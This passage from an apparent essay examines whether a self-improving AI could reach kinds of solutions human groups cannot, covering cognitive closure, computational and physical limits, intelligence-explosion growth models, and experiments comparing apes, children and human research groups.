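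These methods fail when the parts of an idea look worthless until all of them are together and nobody has a concept that compresses them. Natural selection has a similar problem with wheels. In such cases, a larger working memory might let a mind find solutions that human groups could not, but memory alone would not be enough. A mind that could hold all 10,000 facts would still have to notice which four belonged together without testing every combination. That ability depends on how the mind recalls and compares things, which is part of its design. Whether many important discoveries have this structure is unknown, and history is hard to use as evidence because people know only the discoveries they managed to make.

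### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that some problems are beyond people for a different reason, which more time or a notebook would not fix. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, and McGinn saw no reason why the series should end with people.

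McGinn's example was consciousness. He believed that some natural property of the brain explains it but that people will never understand this property. People can observe their experiences only through introspection and their neurons only by examining the brain, and he argued that no concept derived from either source could connect the two. A mind that forms concepts differently might find the connection simple. If he is right, the way a thinker is built directly limits what it can understand.

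The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals is misleading. Monkeys cannot understand questions about electrons, so they are not baffled by them, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This weakens the analogy but does not refute McGinn, because people could ask what the Sun was made of for thousands of years before they had any of the concepts needed to answer. But they did eventually get those concepts without any change to their brains.

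Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis develop this last point in *The End of Science?* (2020). They distinguish between representing part of the world accurately and having an intuitive feel for the representation. Nobody can picture a particle in a superposition of states, but physicists can use quantum theory to predict the results of experiments very precisely. So lacking an intuition for a subject doesn't prove that science can't explain it. Boudry and his colleagues also argue that nobody can infer the limits of science from the limits of one unaided brain. Telescopes and detectors turn invisible radiation into images, mathematical notation lets people work with what they can't imagine, and members of a group correct one another's mistakes. People can also combine these ways of extending their abilities and use them to make new ones.

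This is a good answer to anyone who infers that some mysteries are permanent because human brains evolved for other purposes. It gives less support to the view that people have no such limits. A long list of solved problems cannot show that human groups could solve every problem, because any problem they could not solve would still be unsolved or would never have occurred to anyone. The answer also depends on what counts as an instrument. If AI systems count, it concerns only what people can solve indirectly.

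McGinn's argument is also narrower than the claim. It concerns understanding, and people often find solutions they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. People who could never grasp a theory might still find a useful drug or device by trial and error.

### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits apply to every possible thinker, so they restrict how far a redesigned mind could get ahead of people. Genewein and colleagues list several, but caution that these limits are rarely enough to determine whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

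Physics limits how much computation is possible. Bremermann's limit, which follows from quantum mechanics and relativity, is about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for each kilogram of matter. A computer with the mass of the Earth that had run at this rate since the Big Bang would have processed fewer than 10<sup>93</sup> bits. Neither machines nor people could therefore search through 10<sup>1699</sup> strings, so any mind that finds a long proof must search more selectively. The speed of light also delays messages between the parts of a large system, and erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. These limits still allow far more computing power than the human brain has. Most estimates put the brain more than thirty powers of ten below Bremermann's limit.

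Some problems have no completely general method of solution. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of the result, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a machine can list, leaves some statements about numbers neither provable nor refutable. Neither result makes any particular question unanswerable by every method. In 2024 a group of online volunteers finished working out which of the very simple Turing machines with five states and two symbols stop when started on a blank tape. A better mind might settle many more cases than people can, but no method it used could settle them all.

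The theory of computational complexity is about problems that computers can solve in principle but perhaps not in a reasonable time. Its central question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A Sudoku solution, for example, is much easier to check than to find. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, but the question was still open in late November 2026. If the answer is no, then no intelligence has a fast method for every case of the hardest of these problems. A proof that the answer is yes would not necessarily provide a method fast enough to use.

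Even experts can be wrong about where such limits lie. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, states that the time needed to solve a basic problem called 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. The problem is to decide whether true or false values for the variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Hundreds of other results relied on the hypothesis. In October 2026, AI-generated work from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it with algorithms that take 2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup> steps, where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, showed that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible and that many of the old results survive under it with almost the same exponents.

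The new algorithms also have no practical use yet, although they disproved a supposed limit on every intelligence. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that no algorithm of the same general type as Anthropic's can beat the best existing methods on 3SAT in general with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables. The observable universe contains only about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. OpenAI's algorithm becomes faster than existing methods only on even larger problems.

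AI has also proved new limits. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the more familiar determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Formulas built from additions and multiplications can compute large determinants efficiently by reusing intermediate results. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the new proofs show such formulas can't do the same for the permanent, because the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. An intelligence that redesigned its own hardware would face the same limit if it used these formulas.

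Results of this kind usually concern solving the worst case or finding an exact answer, and much useful work requires neither. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is hard in general, but in 2006 the program Concorde found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points from a chip-design problem. Better ideas about the cases that arise in practice can therefore bring large gains even if P ≠ NP.

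Chaotic systems limit prediction because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision extends a forecast by only about twenty days. No amount of intelligence can replace the missing measurements. A better forecaster could still get closer to the limit, estimate the probabilities of different outcomes, or predict averages such as next summer's typical temperature. It might also steer a chaotic system with repeated small corrections instead of predicting it far ahead.

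Experiments limit how fast research can go. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, however quickly the researchers think. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only where people or machines already know enough to make the simulations accurate. Amdahl's law applies to fast minds as it does to large groups. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of a project, infinitely fast thinking can make the project at most ten times faster. Better thinking could exceed that limit if it reduced the number of experiments needed, either by choosing more informative ones or by learning more from existing data.

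## What growth models assume about better and more numerous researchers

Forecasters usually use an equation from economics to estimate how fast a self-improving AI would progress. It relates the pace of discovery to the number of researchers and how much they have already discovered. To apply it to AI, forecasters have to decide how many ordinary researchers a better researcher is worth. That decision is directly relevant to whether enough people could match a redesigned mind.

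### The standard equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. The philosopher Toby Ord examines its use for AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. In his notation, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>

- *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising.
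- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *δ* is the productivity of each researcher.
- *λ*, which is at most 1, is the parallel penalty. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate work and spend time coordinating.
- *β*, which is above 0, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* rises. Economists call this "fishing out", since the easiest catches go first.

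Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δ* *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises, so steady growth requires more and more researchers.

The best-known evidence that *β* is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at a stable rate. For example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as at the start.

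### When AI does the research

If AI systems do all the research, *L* becomes an amount of AI labour. Ord writes this as *L* = *C* · *A*, where *C* is the computing power devoted to research and *A* now stands for the efficiency of the AI, meaning how much work it does with each unit of computing power. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

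d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>1 + *λ* − *β*</sup>

Better software means more researchers, which adds *λ* to the exponent on *A*, but the next improvement is harder to find, which subtracts *β*. If computing power stays fixed, progress speeds up when *λ* is greater than *β*, because the exponent is then above 1.

Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4. The exponent is then 1.2, and each doubling of *A* takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. Infinitely many doublings take about 93 months in total, so *A* goes to infinity in under eight years, at a point mathematicians call a singularity.

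Now suppose *β* is 0.8, which makes the exponent 0.8. Each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. The first four take 12, 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months, and the tenth takes about three and a half years. *A* never stops rising, but the feedback loop is too weak to keep its growth rate from falling towards zero. If *λ* and *β* are equal, growth is exponential.

The growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. In the chip industry, ideas got harder to find only slowly compared with the progress they brought. The number of researchers doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, which implies that *β* was only about a fifth of *λ*.

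### More labour, not more intelligence

In this derivation, when *A* has risen a millionfold, the same chips run a million times as many AI researchers, each no cleverer than the first. Ord points out that this is not really a model of an intelligence explosion and suggests calling it a "labour explosion". In Bostrom's terms, the result is a collective superintelligence with no gain in quality. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the fastest route presumably includes both kinds of improvement.

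Modellers have a good reason for leaving intelligence out. It is clear what it means to double the number of researchers on the same chips, but there is no agreed meaning for doubling their intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a measure of strength that gives the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

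*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability and compares efficiency gains to population growth. If AI systems become more capable but no more efficient, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and a fixed population cannot sustain exponential growth in this kind of model. This follows from the assumption that ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate whoever is looking for them. Someone who believes a redesigned mind would find different ideas has reason to reject that assumption.

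Even if efficiency (*A*) went to infinity, AI could remain worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord notes that performance may level off on tasks where no such check exists.

### Generation time

In the equation, every improvement also takes effect instantly. In practice, researchers have to design a better system, build or train it, and put it to work before it can help with the next one. The length of this cycle is the *generation time*. It ranges from seconds for changes to a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to today's chip-printing technology. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise gives the shortest delays for software improvements and the longest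 for building chip factories. Chips are therefore the slowest part of an AI's substrate to change.

An extreme example shows why the cycle matters. Suppose that *A* starts at 2 and rises by *A*<sup>2</sup> per year. If improvements take effect instantly, *A* reaches infinity after six months. If they take effect once a year, *A* goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, which is enormous but still finite after four years.

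The same reasoning applies to any minimum generation time. If every cycle takes at least a day, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to *A*, however large, so *A* is still finite on that date.

Even without a floor, the generation time has to shrink quickly enough for a singularity to occur. Ray Solomonoff, who also devised the method of prediction that Hall cited, imagined in 1985 that computers might take over designing faster computers. If the first cycle took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many cycles would fit into four years. But if the cycles took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity.

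Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a plausible course in which growth starts exponential at human speed, accelerates as generation times shorten, settles into a much faster exponential as they approach their minimum, and finally levels off. This could still be dangerously fast, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without any singularity.

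Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. If it is above 1, a small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next cycle. In his simplest model, extra staff and computing power speed up progress but don't change this number, and the effect of a gain can't multiply by more than this number in each cycle. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that improvements are amplifying themselves, and people may not notice at first when they start to.

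### Converting smarter researchers into copies

To include intelligence in the equation, forecasters need a way to express greater intelligence as an equivalent number of extra researchers. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden give one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They count AI software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the copies would. They therefore model a smarter AI as a larger number of AIs.

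Because of the parallel penalty, matching a modest gain takes many copies. If *λ* is 0.5, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers. Matching an improvement that makes a team ten times as productive then takes a hundred times as many researchers, and matching a thousandfold gain takes a million times as many. Davidson and Houlden use a *λ* of 0.6, which by itself would mean that matching the tenfold gain takes about 46 times as many researchers. But they also assume that half of software progress depends on computing power for experiments, which extra researchers cannot supply, and this raises the figure to over 2,000.

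In general, a gain of *G* is equivalent to having *G*<sup>1/*λ*</sup> times as many researchers. This number can exceed the number of people who have ever lived, but it is always finite. Anyone who uses the formula therefore already assumes that enough ordinary researchers could match any researcher, however intelligent.

The exchange rate also has a large effect on the forecast. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many times AI software doubles when research effort doubles. Like *λ*/*β* in the simpler equation, this figure must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision by the research institute Epoch AI. Developers can use more efficient training to make a more capable model, and Davidson and Houlden judge that this is worth about twice as many doublings, so they raise the figure to 2.8. Their evidence for this factor of two is thin, as small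 machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

After several more adjustments up and down, they arrive at a median of 1.2. Without the doubling for capability, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down. They also separately estimate efficiency alone, with fewer adjustments, and get between 1 and 2. They give a probability of about 60 per cent that AI software will bring more than three years of progress within one year, and about 20 per cent that it will bring more than ten, though they put little faith in the specific numbers.

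### The objection that no number of people would be enough

One reader objected that there may be no exchange rate between better researchers and more of them. A few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances each month that almost no number of people working in parallel could make in the same time. The reader imagined someone who had memorised and understood the entire internet. This person would approach each problem in a way nobody had tried, and might easily find ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone else to find. Past data on how quickly ideas get harder to find would then be little help in predicting what this person could discover.

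Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter researchers, and that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius. But he replied that the model only needs to get small steps right. Suppose that progress becomes 1.5 times as fast if the number of researchers triples, or if researchers are instead one standard deviation more productive than average (better than about 84 per cent of their colleagues). If every further standard deviation has the same effect, six standard deviations make progress about 11 times as fast. The model represents this as 729 times as many researchers, although that many average people might achieve far less.

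On this account, two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out. The model treats greater intelligence as equivalent to more copies, even when the difference in intelligence is large, and it assumes that extra copies keep helping without limit, which real copies would not. Davidson also accepted that the gains from intelligence might be larger above the human range, because nobody else as intelligent as the world's most intelligent researcher has already found the ideas that are easy at that level. He called this a big source of uncertainty.

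This is a reasonable defence of a forecast about pace, provided the steps stay the same size beyond the measured range. But it treats the copies as a unit of productivity rather than an actual crowd, so the model no longer gives any reason to think that a large enough group of people could do what the smarter researcher does.

Cunningham and colleagues use an exponent to represent the trade-off between quality and quantity. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, existing estimates imply that one extra point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more AI labour. They also calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. In September 2026, they roughly estimated this productivity gain at 9 per cent per point since coding agents launched in early 2025, though it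 was probably rising. One point is the difference between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so these figures concern small steps. They write that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood.

### Limits on working in parallel

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, disputes the assumption that extra researchers always help. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. In the standard equation, by contrast, a large enough *L* makes progress arbitrarily fast, whatever the value of *λ*.

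Trammell therefore adds another input, *parallelisation technology*, meaning anything that helps people or machines divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Software that manages teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. The pace of progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. This limit resembles the one in Amdahl's law, except that better technology can raise it.

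Whether an explosion follows depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growing research effort, the standard result holds. If it lags behind the effort but rises faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which of these cases is realistic. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and observing at what group size extra agents stop helping.

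AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies don't need years of training and can read one another's records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off improvement, but not to remove the ceiling on what adding researchers can achieve. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and additional researchers help only if they can find different things to do.

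A ceiling of this kind is one way the reader's objection could be true. Suppose today's tools allow at most 10,000 people to work usefully on a problem, and *λ* is 0.5. The largest useful team is then 100 times as fast as one person. If an AI were 1,000 times as fast as one person, no number of people could match its pace. That team could still make the same progress by working ten times as long as the AI, unless something other than pace held it back.

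The equation also leaves out how much researchers differ from one another, because every version of *L* is only a quantity. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Copies of a single AI model currently share most of their biases, which he considers a severe limitation. But because neural networks are easier to alter than brains, he expects AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones. Changing the thinkers in this way might lead them to solutions that people would not think of.

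### Research taste

Trammell also mentions *research taste*, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. If AI systems developed better taste, research could speed up without any more researchers. In some forecasts, this effect is very large. Davidson and Houlden cite two estimates from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, both of them guesses about systems that did not yet exist. The first is that an AI that matched the best human programmers but had weaker research taste would multiply the speed of software progress by 5. The second is that an AI that matched the best human researchers in everything would multiply it by 417.

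The simplest way to add taste to the equation is to multiply the right-hand side by another factor. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a year, and one in a hundred leads to an improvement, so it finds ten improvements a year. Researchers whose choices are twice as good would find twenty with the same chips. Hiring more people with the old level of taste would not double the number of improvements unless they also had more chips.

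But the first laboratory could find the same twenty improvements in two years if the right experiments were somewhere on its list. Taste would change which improvements a laboratory could find only if researchers with poor taste would never think of certain experiments. A single multiplier can't represent the difference between trying an experiment late and never trying it. Cunningham and colleagues leave modelling research taste to future work.

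### Why models of pace cannot settle a difference in kind

All these models measure progress with a single number, or at most a few. Two research programmes that reach the same value of *A* count as having made the same progress, even if one used familiar ideas and the other used ideas that no person would have had. The models' results therefore cannot show whether the two programmes found different kinds of solutions.

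The standard equation also cannot show a difference in reach, because in it any fixed number of researchers will eventually reach every level of *A*. In the first worked case, with *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, suppose that a fixed number of people start at the same pace as the AI. The AI raises *A* a thousandfold in just under six years, and the people do so in about 57 years. Genewein and colleagues' test allows its hypothetical experts ten years, in which the people would raise *A* only about 24-fold, so the AI would pass the test through speed alone.

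Such models still help answer questions about the pace of progress. They identify what must be true for progress to accelerate and show that the length of a development cycle can matter more than the size of each improvement.

A modeller could represent a difference in reach by giving human groups a lower ceiling on *A* than redesigned machines. Ord considers several possible ceilings. For example, the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power, and an explosion might stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it. Davidson and Houlden place the limit of AI software between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research, and admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. They also leave out the possibility that superhuman AI would open up qualitatively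 new forms of progress. A modeller could work out the consequences of a lower ceiling for people, but evidence for that ceiling would have to come from studying actual minds and the solutions they find.

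## Evidence from apes, brains and human groups

People and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago. Since then, brains in the human line have roughly tripled in size, and people have made telescopes, vaccines and particle accelerators, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as stones for cracking nuts. This is the only known case in which new kinds of solutions followed a change in the brain. But human culture also began to accumulate during this period, and researchers disagree about whether that or the change in the brain mattered more.

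### Two explanations of human success

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes human dominance to the brain. He argued that natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in ability did not require exponentially more selection. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Bostrom's 2014 book also attributes human dominance to a modest advantage in general intelligence over other apes.

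The anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits accumulated culture for human success. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the fibres for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but leaves enough poison to cause illness years later, so people can't easily learn from experience why the extra steps matter. The recipe keeps them healthy even though they don't know why it works. Henrich also describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers' brains were no worse, and they ate the same fern as their hosts, but they lacked the local knowledge to prepare it properly.

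Henrich also gives the example of Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours but who made simpler tools. He told the journalist Ed Yong in *United We Improve* (2013) that for making complex tools, "it's better to be social than smart". He suggested that Neanderthals made simpler tools because they lived in smaller and more scattered groups, whereas many scientists inferred that they were less intelligent.

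The timing of human inventions also seems to favour culture. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd point out in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015) that major increases in technological complexity came long after people with modern anatomy appeared. However, skulls reveal little about how brains were wired. A 2018 study of fossil skulls found that the human brain reached its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so some of the relevant brain changes may have been recent.

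Henrich accepts that the brain changed. He argues that a growing stock of useful knowledge favoured people who were good at learning it, and that their descendants could then add to it. Some evidence from apes fits this account. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos, whose species is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones. If generations of social learning made the Sumatran species better at solving problems alone, then culture and brains improved each other, and their effects cannot be neatly separated.

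The two explanations still have different consequences for a redesigned mind. If human brains became better at searching for solutions, another redesign might improve that search again. If they mainly became good enough at learning from others for culture to accumulate, people have already passed the important threshold. A mind that learned from others somewhat better than people do might then progress faster, but without a second transformation on the same scale.

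### Comparing toddlers with apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the two explanations by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose this age because the children had not yet learned to read or started school. The children should have done better on every task if human brains are better at everything, but only on the social tasks if people evolved special skills for taking part in culture.

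The physical tasks included judging quantities, using tools and following a reward as the experimenter moved it between hiding places. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, understand a gesture or work out what somebody was trying to do.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
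| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

At two and a half, a child's brain is roughly four fifths of its adult volume and more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall but much better at learning from people, which supports the cultural explanation.

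Those who credit the brain can reply that it also produces the social skills. Herrmann and colleagues think these skills evolved, so on their own account a change in the brain made human culture possible. They also suggest that their results could mean humans evolved a general ability to reason about hidden causes, including intentions, since the children did better on three of the four causality tasks, including the one with the noise. That would be closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind.

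The children's age is also a problem, because human brains mature slowly and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Human adults have mature brains, but testing them would have added years of culture to the comparison.

Later work casts doubt on how well these tasks detect differences between brains. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of the apes, although their brains are less than half the size of a chimpanzee's. Ravens also did about as well as great apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. If such different brains earn similar scores, the equal physical scores of toddlers and chimpanzees may reflect the design of the tasks more than what a large brain can do. The raven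 results are also weak evidence against the stronger claim, because bird brains have a different layout from primate brains, yet this difference in substrate produced no obvious difference in results on these problems.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate with a brain that size. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved four human brains into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples of it. They estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. Rodent brains scale differently, because species with more neurons also have larger neurons. By her estimate, a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms.

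Supporters of the brain explanation can take this as evidence that scale is powerful. If the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with more neurons, evolution took primates from cracking nuts to doing physics without a new brain architecture. This suggests that adding capacity to a suitable design can make new kinds of solutions possible. It gives less support to the idea that the design itself must change.

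Henrich's side can argue that if the human brain is just a large primate brain, something other than the brain probably made people unusual. Whales support this argument. A 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than people have, yet whales have no technology. But whales also have no hands and cannot make fire under water, so a large brain may be necessary for technology but not sufficient. Neuron counts also leave out how neurons connect, so human brains could differ from those of other primates in ways a count would miss.

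The essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses the history of brains to argue against large gains from redesign. Evolution has been modifying neural circuits for half a billion years and has produced similar solutions in distant lineages, and AI researchers have since arrived at neural networks too. The essay concludes that there is probably no radically better design close to any known one. But evolution works by small steps that must each be useful, and AI researchers took inspiration from brains. These similar results are therefore weaker evidence about designs that neither evolution nor researchers would easily reach.

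### Whether larger groups do better

Comparisons between species can't separate the effects of brains from those of culture, because species differ in both. Experiments on people can change only the group while keeping brains roughly the same. If larger or better-organised groups find solutions that other groups never find, then changing the group can be enough to produce a new kind of solution.

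In 2013 Derex and colleagues asked 366 male students to design an arrowhead or a fishing net in a computer game, as Science News Explores describes in *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first watched a video demonstration, then had 15 rounds to improve their designs, and saw their teammates' designs and scores after each round. Most began with worse tools than the one in the video. By the end, groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten it, and the two group sizes did about equally well.

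Science News reported the result under the headline *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, but the experiment did not vary brains, so it could not compare their effect with that of group size. The effect of group size is also disputed. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse than smaller ones.

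Other experiments also gave conflicting results. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines* describes one in which successive sets of people learned complex tasks such as tying knots. Performance improved far more over the generations when people could learn from five predecessors than when they could learn from one. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with paper planes, which flew further over the generations only when each person saw a single predecessor's work. With two or four predecessors, participants had access to better planes but did not improve on them, possibly because they could not keep so many designs in mind.

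Evidence from real societies is mixed too. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones. Similar studies of hunter-gatherers have not found this pattern. Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania. He argued that after rising seas cut the island off from Australia, its people lost complex skills because the population was too small to maintain them. According to a more recent review of the archaeology, cited in the paper-plane study, Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, including canoes.

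Even where larger groups do better, the benefit of adding people may shrink quickly. In the model in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the amount of culture a fully connected population can accumulate grows with the logarithm of its size, so growing from a thousand people to ten thousand adds as much as growing from a million to ten million. If real research works the same way, people could match a better thinker only by repeatedly multiplying their numbers.

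### How groups get stuck

Groups of the same size can also differ greatly in what they find. A problem is like a landscape in which each point is a possible solution and the point's height is how well that solution works. Repeatedly taking small steps upwards leads to the top of a single smooth hill, but in a landscape with many peaks it often leads to a *local optimum*, a peak that is higher than everything near it but lower than peaks elsewhere. Leaving that peak means accepting worse results for a while.

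Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, built a game with this structure in which groups of six tried to develop a remedy for a virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, which makes 24 groups. Each student had 72 trials.

The players started with six ingredients and tested three at a time, with repeats allowed, which gives 56 possible remedies. One remedy unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. Remedies made with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and the B path worked the same way. A group needed both A3 and B3 to go further. But a player who had reached A3 would score lower by going back to the start of the B path, so each step along one path made the other less attractive.

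In half of the groups, everyone saw the remedies of all five teammates after every trial. The other groups consisted of three pairs. Players in these groups normally saw only their partner's work, but one member of a pair occasionally visited another pair.

Fully connected groups did better at first. Players tended to copy successful teammates, and in almost 70 per cent of cases they adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so everyone in a group was soon following the same path. Half of the groups found A3 and a third found B3, but none found both. On average, they made their best remedy after 35 of their 72 trials.

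Of the groups split into pairs, 58 per cent found both ingredients, and all of these combined them and reached the next level. The pairs had often followed different paths while apart, and they shared their results during visits. In three of the five groups that failed, all the pairs happened to choose the same path. In the other two, pairs on different paths made contact too early, and everyone switched to whichever path was ahead.

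The people, their numbers and the time available were all comparable, and only the pattern of contact differed. Even so, one kind of group repeatedly found solutions that the other never did, which resembles a difference in reach. So when an AI is compared with a research community that has been stuck for decades, the community may have been stuck because it was badly organised. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the best possible team in their yardstick.

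Isolation doesn't help with every problem. Derex and Boyd discuss an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which well-connected groups did better at finding the highest point on a rugged two-dimensional map. Players there could jump to any point at any time, so one lucky guess could lead the whole group to a higher point. In the remedy game, players couldn't try the best solutions until someone had made the earlier discoveries. Isolation also has drawbacks outside the laboratory, because small groups lose skills more easily and innovate more slowly.

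A redesigned mind might escape a local optimum by imagining the combination of A3 and B3 before it had found either. People can sometimes do this too, but the players could not, because nothing in the game showed that the two paths would meet. In such cases, even a very intelligent player would have to explore the less rewarding path without knowing whether it led anywhere. A group that followed a simple rule, with half its members taking each path, would do just as well.

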